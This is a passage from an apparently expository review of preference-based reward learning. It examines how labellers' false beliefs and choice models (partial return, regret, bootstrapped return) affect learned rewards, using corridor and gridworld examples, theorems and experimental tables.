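The corridor is a smaller version of an example from Marklund and Van Roy. In their grid, a labeller wants a robot to reach some treasure and believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. They show that the same thing happens in general. With unlimited data, the program recovers the advantages that the labeller calculated on the wrong map, and then looks for a reward function that gives the same advantages on the right map:

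$$A^*_{\text{right map},\ \hat r} = A^*_{\text{labeller's map},\ r}$$

The best policy under the learned reward $\hat r$ is the one that the labeller wrongly thinks is best. If the labeller's map is correct, the learned reward ranks policies in the same order as the true reward.

A program that assumes partial return treats the labeller's advantages as rewards. This is fairly harmless when the labeller knows the true optimal values, but here the program would learn a reward of 0 for pushing against the wall and −2 for stepping away from it, so the agent would still stay at the wall.

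A labeller who never looks ahead can mislead a regret learner too. In another example from Marklund and Van Roy, an agent in a good state can stay, for a very small negative reward, or move, for zero reward, to a bad state where every step gives a reward of −1. A labeller who compares single steps by partial return will tend to prefer moving. Regret learning treats this preference as already accounting for the bad state, so the agent learns that moving is better and moves. This may help explain why, in Knox and colleagues' simulations, fitting the regret model to partial-return labels did more harm than fitting the partial-return model to regret labels.

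### Why more comparisons do not help

A second labeller could know the corridor perfectly and actually want the agent to stand at the wall, with exactly the rewards that the program learned. For every pair of segments, this labeller and the mistaken one would have the same probability of preferring each segment, so no number of comparisons could show which of them was answering.

Random errors average out as the number of comparisons grows. A labeller with the right map picks B by accident about 2% of the time. The observed share of choices for B will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points over 100 comparisons of this pair, and by about 0.13 over 10,000. The program's estimate of the difference in regret therefore settles on the correct figure of 4 in favour of A. With the mistaken labeller, the estimate settles just as quickly on 2 in favour of B, so more data only reduces the uncertainty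 around the wrong reward.

Asking other people helps if they don't share the belief. Suppose 30% of labellers have the wrong map and the program pools everyone's answers. The labellers as a group prefer A 72% of the time, so the program infers a difference in regret of about 1 instead of 4. If more than about 56% have the wrong map, the group prefers B more often than A.

When people look ahead and the program assumes partial return, the learned reward also depends on which clips the program shows. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two actions whose true rewards are 0 and 0.5. Suppose clips of the worse action usually end in a state the labeller values at 1, and clips of the better action in a state valued at −1. Adding each action's reward to the value of its end state gives 1 and −0.5, so the labeller picks the worse action 82% of the time. If pairs like this are common enough,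 the program will give the worse action the higher reward, even if the labeller's expectations are correct.

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies feedback that is systematically biased in some fraction of situations. It gives a lower bound on how far any program with a limited number of questions falls short, even if the program chooses its questions as it goes. If an oracle flags the biased situations, the program can concentrate its questions there and reduce the expected shortfall to a chosen level. In the corridor, though, more questions about the cells near the wall would get the same wrong answers. A flag would help only if it also made the program interpret those answers differently, and it isn't clear who could provide such a flag in a task that nobody can plan.

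The program's own errors about the world do not average out either. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a program that cannot observe the state of the world directly. A chatbot, for example, has access to what a user types but not to what the user believes or wants. The program infers the hidden state using a slightly wrong model learned from data. The analysis assumes that the labellers' choices, by contrast, follow the logistic rule applied to the correct inferences.

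Zolnouri and Cayci divide the error in the learned reward into three parts. The first shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. The second depends on how accurate the program's model is, and more comparisons don't reduce it. The third comes from a technical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable.

Errors in the inferred state can also build up, because each inference starts from the one before. The researchers prove that this accumulation is limited if

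$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

Here $\kappa_P$ measures how much the possible next states overlap when an agent takes the same action from different states, and $\kappa_\Phi$ measures how much the observations from different states overlap. If $\kappa_P$ is 0.8 and $\kappa_\Phi$ is 0.5, then $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the accumulated error is at most twice the error a single step can add. In the corridor, $\kappa_P$ is 0 because moving right from cell 2 never leads to the same cell as moving right from cell 4, so the condition cannot hold. The guarantee covers tasks where the effects of an action fade quickly, but looking ahead matters most in tasks where those effects last.

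### Can a small error do serious damage?

Most labellers will be slightly wrong about many facts, rather than badly wrong about one like the labeller in the corridor. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no formula for human behaviour will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct formula gives a nearly correct reward.

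*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by the same researchers, examines methods that infer a reward function from what a person does rather than from which clips they prefer. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where the two functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the order is reversed. Skalse and Abate prove that if the program's model of the environment differs at all from the one the person acts on, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one, which they call a very large distance. This holds whether the person's model or the program's is wrong, and the same result applies to any mismatch in the discount factor.

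A lottery shows why a small error in someone's estimate of a probability can matter so much. Suppose a ticket gains 9 or loses 1 under one reward function, and gains 9,490 or loses 500 under another. If the chance of winning is 5%, the ticket is worth −0.5 on average under both. Someone who believes the chance is 5% would behave the same way under either function, so their behaviour cannot show which one they have. If the chance is really 6%, the ticket is worth −0.4 under the first function and +99.4 under the second. Higher stakes could make this difference arbitrarily large.

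These theorems are about behaviour, but something similar probably applies to comparisons based on regret, because they reveal the optimal advantages, as do the actions of a person who follows the standard logistic-type rule of choosing better actions more often. Comparisons of results could reveal more, because a labeller who sees both a winning and a losing ticket shows what each outcome is worth to them.

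The theorems also describe the worst case, so they show that large errors are possible but not that they are common. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, as long as the true one is not among them. They also point out that misjudging how random people's choices are does no harm under the standard rule. Suppose the labeller in the corridor prefers A only 88% of the time because they are careless. The program will infer a difference in regret of 2 instead of 4. Halving all the rewards would explain this, and it leaves the best policy unchanged.

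Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied people who act on false beliefs that the program doesn't allow for, again using demonstrations instead of comparisons. They proved that, when actions vary continuously, the error in the learned reward can be very large even if the person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the program's assumptions. But the proof relies on a person who departs from those assumptions at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

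Hong and colleagues prove that, under a further condition, the average error in the learned reward is at most proportional to the error in the program's model of the person. The condition, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them choose vanilla. They give a simple navigation task where the condition fails, but find that many natural biases satisfy it.

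For false beliefs about the world, the error in the model of the person is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, and $\Delta_P$ the largest gap between the believed and assumed chances of what an action leads to. With two actions, rewards of up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the multiplier is 400. At 0.99 it is 40,000. The bound is therefore too loose to be reassuring in long tasks, although the errors in the experiments grew slowly.

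In one of these experiments, ten people tried to land a simulated spacecraft on a pad. They generally misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A program that assumed near-optimal piloting wrongly estimated where they wanted to land, but its estimate improved steadily as the researchers made its model of the pilots more realistic. However, the program had to learn only the pad's position. In the corridor, a program with only one number to learn could not have learned a reward for pushing against the wall.

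Skalse and Abate object that the result also relies on a poor measure of error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders. They add that the result assumes a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

### When the labeller misjudges the agent

A labeller who knows the world perfectly can still be wrong about how well the agent will act in it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but an imperfect driver might fall off the edge on the way or make a mistake soon afterwards. If a crash were as bad as losing 1,000 minutes and the short road saved 10, the short road would be worth taking only if the chance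 of crashing were below 1%.

A labeller who follows the regret model always prefers the cliff road, because optimal values assume perfect driving from then on. Dandekar and colleagues propose that people instead imagine how the agent will behave after training. Leaving out discounting and a scaling factor, their belief-based preference model is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\sigma_2} A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

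Here $\pi_b$ is the policy that the labeller imagines, and $A^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is how much better it is to take action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow $\pi_b$ than to follow $\pi_b$ from the start. If the labeller imagines a perfect agent, this model is the same as the regret model. The model differs from Assmus and colleagues' model, in which the labeller expects the agent in the clip to carry on unchanged.

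The researchers also consider a labeller's belief ideal if it leads to the best policy that training can produce from the given set of comparisons. This policy may be far from optimal if the agent has limited abilities or there are few comparisons. The ideal is a theoretical reference point, and the researchers do not propose calculating it.

To see what a wrong belief can cost, suppose the labeller's estimate of one action's value in one state differs from the ideal by $\delta$. The expected return $J$ of the trained policy then satisfies

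$$J(\text{trained policy}) \ge J(\text{best achievable policy}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

A wrong belief does harm only if it changes a preference. The labeller's overestimate of the worse action, $\delta$, must therefore be at least as large as the gap in value between the two actions, so the agent loses at most $\delta$ each time it takes the worse one. At worst, the agent is in the affected state at every step, and the discounted total loss is $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is ten times the error, but if the agent spends only 5% of its discounted time in that state, the loss is at most half of $\delta$. When the labeller is wrong about several actions, the largest error replaces $\delta$ in the bound.

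The proof assumes that the labeller compares single steps and never makes a random error. It also assumes that the trained policy stores a separate choice for every state and is consistent with every preference. The proof therefore doesn't cover neural networks, in which a mistaken preference about one state can change what the agent does in others.

### Clumsy agents and cautious labellers

Dandekar and colleagues tested the effect of such beliefs on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent starts in one corner, and the goal, worth 200, is in another corner on the same side. Two cliff cells, each worth −200, lie between them. The agent moves at random in some fraction of its steps, and a simulated labeller assumes a fraction that may be wrong. The researchers trained agents on the labeller's preferences with Contrastive Preference Learning, which learns a policy directly, and measured their average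 returns:

| Noise the labeller assumes | Agent's noise: 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result for three of the four agents. When the agent moved at random half the time, preferences from a labeller who knew this led to a result of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for a labeller who assumed no noise. The second labeller's preferences led the agent to walk close to the cliffs, and it often fell off.

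Other entries fit the theory less well. For an agent with noise of 0.1, the labeller who assumed no noise did better than the one with the correct belief (3.11 against 1.47). For the clumsiest agent, assuming noise of 0.1 was worse than assuming none, although 0.1 was closer to the truth. Averaged over the four agents, a labeller who always assumed a perfect agent would have done slightly better than one whose belief was always correct (−0.37 against −0.42).

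The table also shows that underestimating an agent can lower its return. When labellers wrongly thought a perfect agent was clumsy, its return fell from 7.92 to between 1.71 and 3.49. In this grid, these losses were larger than any caused by overestimating a clumsy agent, even though the cliff road makes overestimation look like the main danger.

### Do people's beliefs about the agent affect their preferences?

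Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people to compare videos of a simulated self-driving car and told them that their preferences would help improve it. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and safely overtake a slower car, another first watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video.

Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips that showed only legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that could go badly wrong if the car did it imperfectly, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving. For example, the car either overtook a slow vehicle or stayed behind it.

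After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers analysed 46 from each group. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The researchers describe the effect as small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crash would be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the one who had seen the safe drive. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either.

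This is reasonable evidence that beliefs about an agent can affect preferences, although the analysis used only answers people gave with extreme confidence. The crash might also have made people more cautious about driving in general. To check this, the researchers asked people what the car still needed to learn, and a language model rated the answers for how safe they made the car seem. The ratings were lower in the group that saw the crash, which suggests that the video changed what people thought of the car. The researchers did not train a car on the preferences, so the study doesn't show how much the difference would matter.

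### When is it right to assume a perfect agent?

According to Dandekar and colleagues, labellers should assume optimal behaviour if they give unlimited preferences without random errors and the agent can learn and carry out the optimal policy. The best policy that training can reach is then the optimal one. With few comparisons, noisy answers or a limited agent, this may no longer be true.

People may reuse the learned reward, which is another reason to assume a perfect agent. Suppose a labeller prefers the longer road because today's car is clumsy. A program that fits the regret model assumes perfect driving, so it can explain this preference only by making the cliff road itself undesirable. If engineers later use the same reward to train a car that never slips, that car will still take the longer road. The labeller's low opinion of one car stays in the reward, just as the false belief about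 the corridor did. Allowing for the agent's weaknesses is therefore more useful for training that agent than for finding out what the labeller wants.

### When the program misjudges the agent

Cho and colleagues object to the optimal advantage because the program can also be wrong about the agent, even if the labeller is not. In their example, the data come from a good agent and a poor one. The good agent does best from one state, where it earns 20, while the poor agent does better from another, where it earns 10. If the program assumes that one optimal agent produced all the data, the results are contradictory. It attributes the difference to chance in the environment and can infer that the wrong state is better.

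Their remedy, Policy-labeled Preference Learning, uses the policy $\pi$ that produced each segment to measure regret as $V^*(s) - Q^\pi(s,a)$. To avoid calculating these values, Cho and colleagues use the same kind of reinforcement learning as Contrastive Preference Learning. They prove that the score of a step is then

$$-\text{regret} = \alpha\left[\log \pi^*(a \mid s) - D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\right]$$

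The logarithm also appears in Contrastive Preference Learning. The new term, $D$, adds up how much the policy's choices differ from the optimal ones at each later step. Suppose a candidate for the optimal policy in the corridor moves right 90% of the time. The beginner, who moves right 75% of the time, adds about 0.09 to $D$ at every later step (before any discounting), while an agent that also moves right 90% of the time adds nothing. During training, this term moves the learned policy towards the policies behind preferred segments and away from those behind rejected ones. The program approximates $D$ from the next few actions in each segment. If it uses zero later actions, the method is the same as Contrastive Preference Learning.

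The researchers compared the two methods on six simulated robot-arm tasks, with four datasets for each. Policy-labeled Preference Learning had the higher success rate in 22 of the 24 cases. Its average gain was about 19 percentage points when the data came from one source and about 25 when they also included runs from a less skilled policy. Much of the gain came from one task, picking an object out of a bin, where its success rate on one of the mixed datasets was 83.8%, compared with 18.0% for the other method. Without that task, the average gains were about 11 and 17 points.

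The results were closer against a method that learns a reward function before training a policy. Policy-labeled Preference Learning did better in 14 of the 24 cases, using about 6% as many parameters, but it did worse on door opening with all four datasets. When programs gathered their own data as they learned, it performed about as well as PEBBLE, another established method, with 8.8% as many parameters.

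Existing datasets often don't record which policy produced a segment. Cho and colleagues tried assuming that the unknown policy would always have taken the actions seen in the segment. This assumption did little harm when all the data came from one source, but considerably more when the sources were mixed.

Their experiments do not test whether people judge segments this way. The preference labels came from a program that had already learned to complete each task every time and chose between segments using its own estimates of regret.

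## Can goals be recovered from judgements that rest on wrong beliefs?

A program that fits the regret model builds a labeller's false expectations into the reward function it learns. Marklund and Van Roy propose learning those expectations from the choices too. Their program uses the same comparisons to fit a reward function $r$ and an estimate $V$ of how much reward the labeller expects from each state onwards. It scores a segment by bootstrapped return, which adds $V$ of the last state to the rewards inside the segment. Once both functions are fitted, the program can train the agent on $r$ alone.

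### The mistaken labeller again

The mistaken labeller in the corridor believes that stepping left from cell 0 leads to the goal. For them, segment B, which ends in cell 0, has a bootstrapped return of −2 − 1 = −3, and segment A, which ends in cell 4, has −2 − 3 = −5. They therefore prefer B as often as they did when judging by regret.

That comparison doesn't show whether the labeller likes being at the wall or expects something good to follow, but a different one does. In one clip, the agent steps from cell 1 to cell 0. In the other, it starts in cell 0, pushes against the wall and stays there. Both clips end in cell 0, so whatever the labeller expects to follow cancels out. The mistaken labeller gives both moves a reward of −1, so they are equally likely to prefer either clip. A labeller who liked being at the wall, with a reward of 0 for pushing and −1 for the step, would prefer the push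 73% of the time.

Under the regret model, these two labellers gave the same answers to every question. A labeller who judges by regret rates the decision to push left, which would be optimal if the wrong map were correct, whereas one who judges by bootstrapped return rates where the agent ended up, which the clip shows is still cell 0.

With enough comparisons, the program infers that every move carries the same penalty and that the labeller overrates cell 0. An agent trained on this reward, whose model includes the wall, will move right from cell 2 and reach the goal in five steps.

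### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method works for a wide class of tasks and beliefs if two axioms hold. The tasks never end and have a finite number of states and actions.

One axiom is that some reward function represents the labeller's preferences between whole futures, including uncertain ones. Under this axiom, the labeller prefers the future with the higher average reward per step. If two futures have the same average, they prefer the one with the higher total after subtracting that average from each step's reward.

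The other axiom connects these preferences to choices between segments. The labeller imagines how the agent will act after a segment ends and how the world will respond. They prefer one segment to another exactly when they would prefer the whole future that begins with it and continues as they imagine. Their beliefs about the agent and the world can be completely wrong, but they must be the same for every segment. Under these beliefs, the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state must not depend on where it starts.

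By the theorem, there is always a pair $(r, V)$ whose bootstrapped returns reproduce the labeller's preferences between segments, and in every such pair $r$ also represents the labeller's preferences between whole futures.

The proof begins with the long-run average. Because the starting point makes no difference in the long run, every future the labeller imagines has the same average reward, $\bar r$. Subtracting it from each step leaves a finite total, which splits into a part inside the segment and a part after it:

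$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[r(s_t,a_t) - \bar r\right] + \tilde V(s_T)$$

This is a bootstrapped return. False beliefs can change $\tilde V$ differently for every state, but they change the rewards only through $\bar r$, which is the same for all states and actions. In a task that never ends, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

Suppose the agent in the corridor can rest at the goal for a reward of 0 per step. One labeller imagines that the agent will reach the goal and stay there, for an average reward of 0 per step. Another imagines that it will keep wandering off and spend a quarter of its time at the goal, for an average of −0.75. The rewards that fit the first labeller's judgements are −1 for a move and 0 for a rest, while those that fit the second's are −0.25 and 0.75. In both cases a rest is worth 1 more than a move, so both reward functions lead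 to the same behaviour.

The rest of the proof shows that no other kind of reward function could fit. When segments end in the same state, $V$ cancels and only the rewards matter. Two candidate reward functions, each rescaled so that the best single step is worth 1 and the worst 0, might value some other step at 0.6 and 0.4. They would then disagree about whether many repetitions of this step are better than the same number of steps split evenly between the best and the worst. They could not both fit the labeller's preferences, so reward functions that fit can differ only in scale and zero point.

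This argument uses segments that a real agent could not produce, because it lets the agent jump between any two states. The condition on the imagined future also excludes some natural beliefs. If a labeller thinks an agent can never leave cell 0 once it enters, entering brings an unlimited loss, and no finite $V$ can represent that. Marklund and Van Roy interpret the condition as a belief that a segment has only a passing effect on the future. Someone watching a clip that ends just before a fatal car crash would not believe this, although they might still choose as if the crash were a large but finite loss.

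A labeller who never looks ahead also breaks the second axiom, since no imagined future in a task with varying rewards would be worth exactly 0 from every state. The researchers solve this by adding a fictitious state with no reward, where the labeller imagines the agent going as soon as the clip ends. The same method could cover any finite expectations, if moving to the fictitious state gave a reward equal to whatever the labeller expects. So the labeller's expectations mainly need to be finite and consistent, even if they don't come from a coherent picture of the future.

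In tasks that end, the zero point of the reward matters, so the program must also use comparisons to learn the reward for resting after the end.

### A simulated test

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid. Two simulated people wanted a robot to go to the top right corner and stay there, so the reward was 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. Both expected the robot to get one step closer to that corner 90% of the time and stay put otherwise. One knew the robot could not pass through the outer walls, but the other believed it would come out on the opposite side of the grid, and so overrated the other corners.

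Each person compared pairs of random three-step walks and chose by the logistic rule. The program recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices, without any impossible jumps. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with the learned rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers had made the task harder by removing all pairs that ended in the same state.

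An error of 0.1 makes an ordinary square look about a tenth as good as the goal. This does no harm here, because the robot can stay at the goal. But in the earlier three-state task, where rewards run from −1 to 20, an error of a tenth of the range could raise the intermediate state's reward from −1 to 1.1, enough to make the agent stay there forever.

The number of comparisons is also large for 25 squares. Christiano and colleagues used 700 for each of their simulated robotics tasks, although their neural networks could generalise from one state to similar ones. The tabular program in this test stored a separate number for each state, so it could not generalise in this way.

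Learning became much slower when the researchers multiplied the first person's expectations by 2, 4 or 8, because large expectations make the effect of rewards on the labeller's choices hard to detect. Suppose one segment contains 1 more point of reward than another. If both end in the same state, the labeller prefers the first segment 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the rewards were equal. If the first segment also ends in a state that the labeller values 8 points more highly, these figures become 99.99% and 99.97%, and it would take a huge number of answers to detect the difference.

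Using only pairs of clips with the same end state made learning faster, especially when the expectations were large. This suggests that the method will be slowest in tasks where most of what matters to the labeller happens after the clip, which are also the tasks where it would be most useful.

### When labellers choose in another way

The simulated people chose exactly as the program assumed. Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when they do not. "Yes" in this table means that, with unlimited comparisons and a correct map, the program learns a reward function that ranks policies correctly:

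| How the labeller chooses | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, on the right map | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, on a wrong map | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return, on any map | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the alternatives in every row. The program can set $V$ to 0 everywhere and learn the rewards if the labeller ignores the future, or the advantages if the labeller judges by regret on the right map. Those advantages lead to the same best policies as the true rewards.

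In that row, the labeller doesn't need to know the best plan. The researchers prove that a program can use advantages measured against any fixed policy as rewards, however bad the policy, as long as the labeller calculates them correctly on the right map. So a labeller who compares every action with what a beginner would achieve still gives useful answers to a program that assumes partial return or bootstrapped return.

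The method fails when the labeller judges by regret using a wrong map. The program again sets $V$ to 0 and learns the advantages, which are now wrong, so the agent in the corridor stays at the wall. The method's success with mistaken labellers therefore depends on whether they judge where the agent ended up or what it decided to do. The delivery study could not distinguish these two ways of judging, because nothing in the task was random and the subjects had learned how every move worked.

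That study found that people give some negative weight to the starting position, which bootstrapped return leaves out. The omission should be harmless in a deterministic task if the program gives every action its own reward. With the study's weights, the program would learn the true reward plus 0.53 times the change in the labeller's estimate at each step. Those changes cancel around any loop, so the best policy stays the same even if the estimates are wrong.

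### Watching what people do

Researchers had earlier tried to separate people's goals from their beliefs by watching them act. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman give the example of Beth, who takes a long route to a vegetarian café rather than a shorter one past a doughnut shop. She may know that she would give in to temptation if she passed the doughnut shop, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

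Their program calculates how probable the observed route is under many combinations of likes, beliefs and self-control. If Beth was almost sure that the noodle shop was open, the best explanation is that she likes noodles. If she knew that it was closed, her route gives no evidence about whether she likes them.

In another example, someone ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a 59% chance that they preferred the café and had given in to temptation, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The judges were guessing too, so the similar percentages don't show that the program was right.

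Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity has no general solution. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

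For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Suppose someone in the corridor walks to the wall and pushes against it. They may want to reach the goal but have the wrong map, or they may want to be at the wall. They may want nothing and walk left out of habit. They may also want to stay as far from the wall as possible and get every decision wrong. Observing them further, even in other environments, doesn't show which explanation is right, because each can predict everything they do.

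Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, fails here. An explanation in which the person acts out of habit only has to describe the behaviour and add that the person wants nothing. A realistic explanation must also include the strength of each of the person's biases, so it is probably longer, although the researchers argue for this without proving it. They do prove that reversing both the goal and the planner barely changes the length of an explanation, so the explanation that someone wants to win and plans badly is about as simple as the explanation that they want to lose and plan well.

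In one poker example, Alice calls a bet with a very strong hand, and two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want Bob's money and know that the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better.

The researchers conclude that a program needs assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as reasonable behaviour, that it cannot learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about each other's motives.

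### Adding assumptions

One possible assumption is that the observer already knows what the person wants in some tasks. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses such tasks to learn a person's false beliefs, then uses those beliefs to interpret behaviour in new tasks. In a simulated grid, this method recovered the rewards accurately. Learning beliefs and rewards together worked much less well, though still better than guessing.

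Even when a person's goals are known, many beliefs can explain the same actions. If the person has only one task, everything they do can be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks, and sometimes also assumed that people's beliefs resemble reality.

They tested the approach on 12 people playing a game that involved landing a spacecraft on one of nine sites. The program inferred that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then replaced each command with one that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players' success rate rose significantly, and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that the program had learned something true about the players' beliefs. However, the beliefs in this game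 could be described by at most seven numbers, and the researchers tested reward learning only on simulated people.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner with a neural network. They simulated 12 kinds of people on random grids, including short-sighted and overconfident ones, and measured what share of the available reward an agent would earn using the learned reward function. The average was 86.4% when the network was first trained to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted to the data, but 2.6% without that first step. Almost all the success therefore depended on assuming that people are close to optimal. Assuming that people plan optimally apart from noise gave 79.7%.

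The flexibility was a disadvantage when the simulated person was optimal. The learned planners scored about 87%, compared with 98.1% for an exact planning formula.

Single decisions are easier to interpret. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who choose between two options without knowing the facts, and whose goals are a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 20%, but not when it is 10%, thinks that getting wet is between four and nine times as bad as carrying an umbrella needlessly. If they always knew whether it would rain, their choices would not reveal this. The paper proves that greater uncertainty makes the trade-off easier to learn, and that the program can learn it exactly even from people who decide imperfectly. But these decisions have no later steps, so people do not have to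 judge what a position is worth.

### What comparisons assume

Marklund and Van Roy suggest that comparisons may require weaker assumptions than actions because a clip shows outcomes. People who walk towards the wall reveal only what they expected to happen, but they can say whether they like the result if they watch an agent standing there.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still partly applies to comparisons, because any set of answers can also be explained as the work of a labeller who chooses badly. A labeller who always preferred the worse clip would give the same answers as one with the opposite goals and expectations who always preferred the better one. The bootstrapped model rules this out by assuming that labellers add up the rewards in a clip correctly and usually choose the clip with the higher score, so that any systematic mistakes must concern what happens after the clip.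 This is a normative assumption too, since the answers alone cannot confirm it.

Goals can plausibly be recovered from such judgements when people can recognise their goal as the agent achieves it. A labeller can see whether a robot has reached a corner, or whether a chess game has ended in a win. In the middle of a chess game, the true reward is 0 for every move, so comparisons there mostly reflect how labellers expect the game to go. The program can still learn that capturing a queen has no reward of its own if labellers are indifferent between different routes to the same position. To learn that winning has a reward, the program must also show labellers how games end.

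The contractors who judged *Pong* and the people who trained virtual dogs are less encouraging examples, because both groups rewarded steps towards the goal for their own sake. If labellers give credit for such steps within a clip, the program will include that credit in the reward it learns, and its separate estimate of $V$ won't remove it.

Gong and Zhang (2020), as described by Marklund and Van Roy, assume that people rate behaviour by how far it departs from what they think is best. That is closer to the regret model, but the program allows for the rater's false beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that the program is given a complete model of how the labeller forms beliefs and has to infer only what they value. The program can then recover the labeller's values up to some ambiguity, which the paper describes exactly. In the corridor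 example, someone would have to build the labeller's wrong map into that model.

### Expectations that change

The bootstrapped model allows only one expectation for each state. So if labellers have different beliefs, the program needs a separate $V$ for each labeller, and therefore more answers from each.

The labeller's expectation may also depend on what the clip shows about the agent. Suppose a labeller compares an agent that walks straight from cell 2 to cell 4 with one that first takes a step back. The true difference in reward is 2. But the labeller may expect the first agent to need three more steps, and the second, which looks like a beginner, to need six. The labeller's scores for the two segments then differ by 5. The program treats $V$ as cancelling because both segments end in cell 4, so it attributes the extra 3 points to the rewards for the steps. In the self-driving car study,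 a video of a crash changed which driving people preferred, which suggests that people do make such judgements.

Labellers may also learn from the clips. The wall clip that distinguishes the two labellers in the corridor would probably correct the mistaken labeller's belief, and that labeller's later answers would then not fit the same $V$ as the earlier ones.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies a similar problem, in which an observer watches the actions of someone who is still learning what is best. Someone who orders the same dish every day may love it or may like every dish equally, so the observer may learn little from their choices beyond a favourite.

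The observer can learn more if the learner follows the logistic rule and their estimates approach the truth. The observer can then infer differences in value by counting choices. If the learner chooses one option 880 times and another 120 times, the inferred difference is log(880/120), or about 2. Early choices reflect poor estimates, but they matter less as the count grows. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error shrinks at almost the rate of one over that square root, multiplied by a factor that is large when the learner rarely tries some options.

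These guarantees are for actions, and they depend on the learner's estimates becoming accurate. A labeller who keeps seeing an agent stuck at a wall may well develop accurate estimates. But practice alone does not ensure this, since the professional Go players made decisions of much the same quality for 66 years.

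## Can training, better questions or hindsight supply the missing estimates?

A better preference model changes how the program interprets labellers' judgements. Researchers have also tried to change the judgements themselves by altering what labellers see, what they learn beforehand or what question they answer. Some of these remedies let labellers judge without estimating the future, while others require someone else to make the estimate.

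Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran five experiments of this kind, mostly with the delivery game from Knox and colleagues' study. Within each experiment, everyone learned the same rewards, and the researchers tried to change only how people used those rewards to compare segments. They steered two groups towards different preference models and gave a control group no such steering.

In this table, agreement is the share of answers that picked the segment with the better score under the target model. The last column shows whether a program, assuming that people answer according to the target model, learned near-optimal behaviour more often from the steered group's answers than from the control group's.

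| What the researchers changed | Target model | People (steered/control) | Agreement, control | Agreement, steered | Significant shift | Near-optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39/42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Yes | More often |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43/42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Yes | More often |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Yes | Less often |
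| Training | Regret | 10/10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Yes | More often |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 10/10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Yes | More often |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 10/10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | No | More often |
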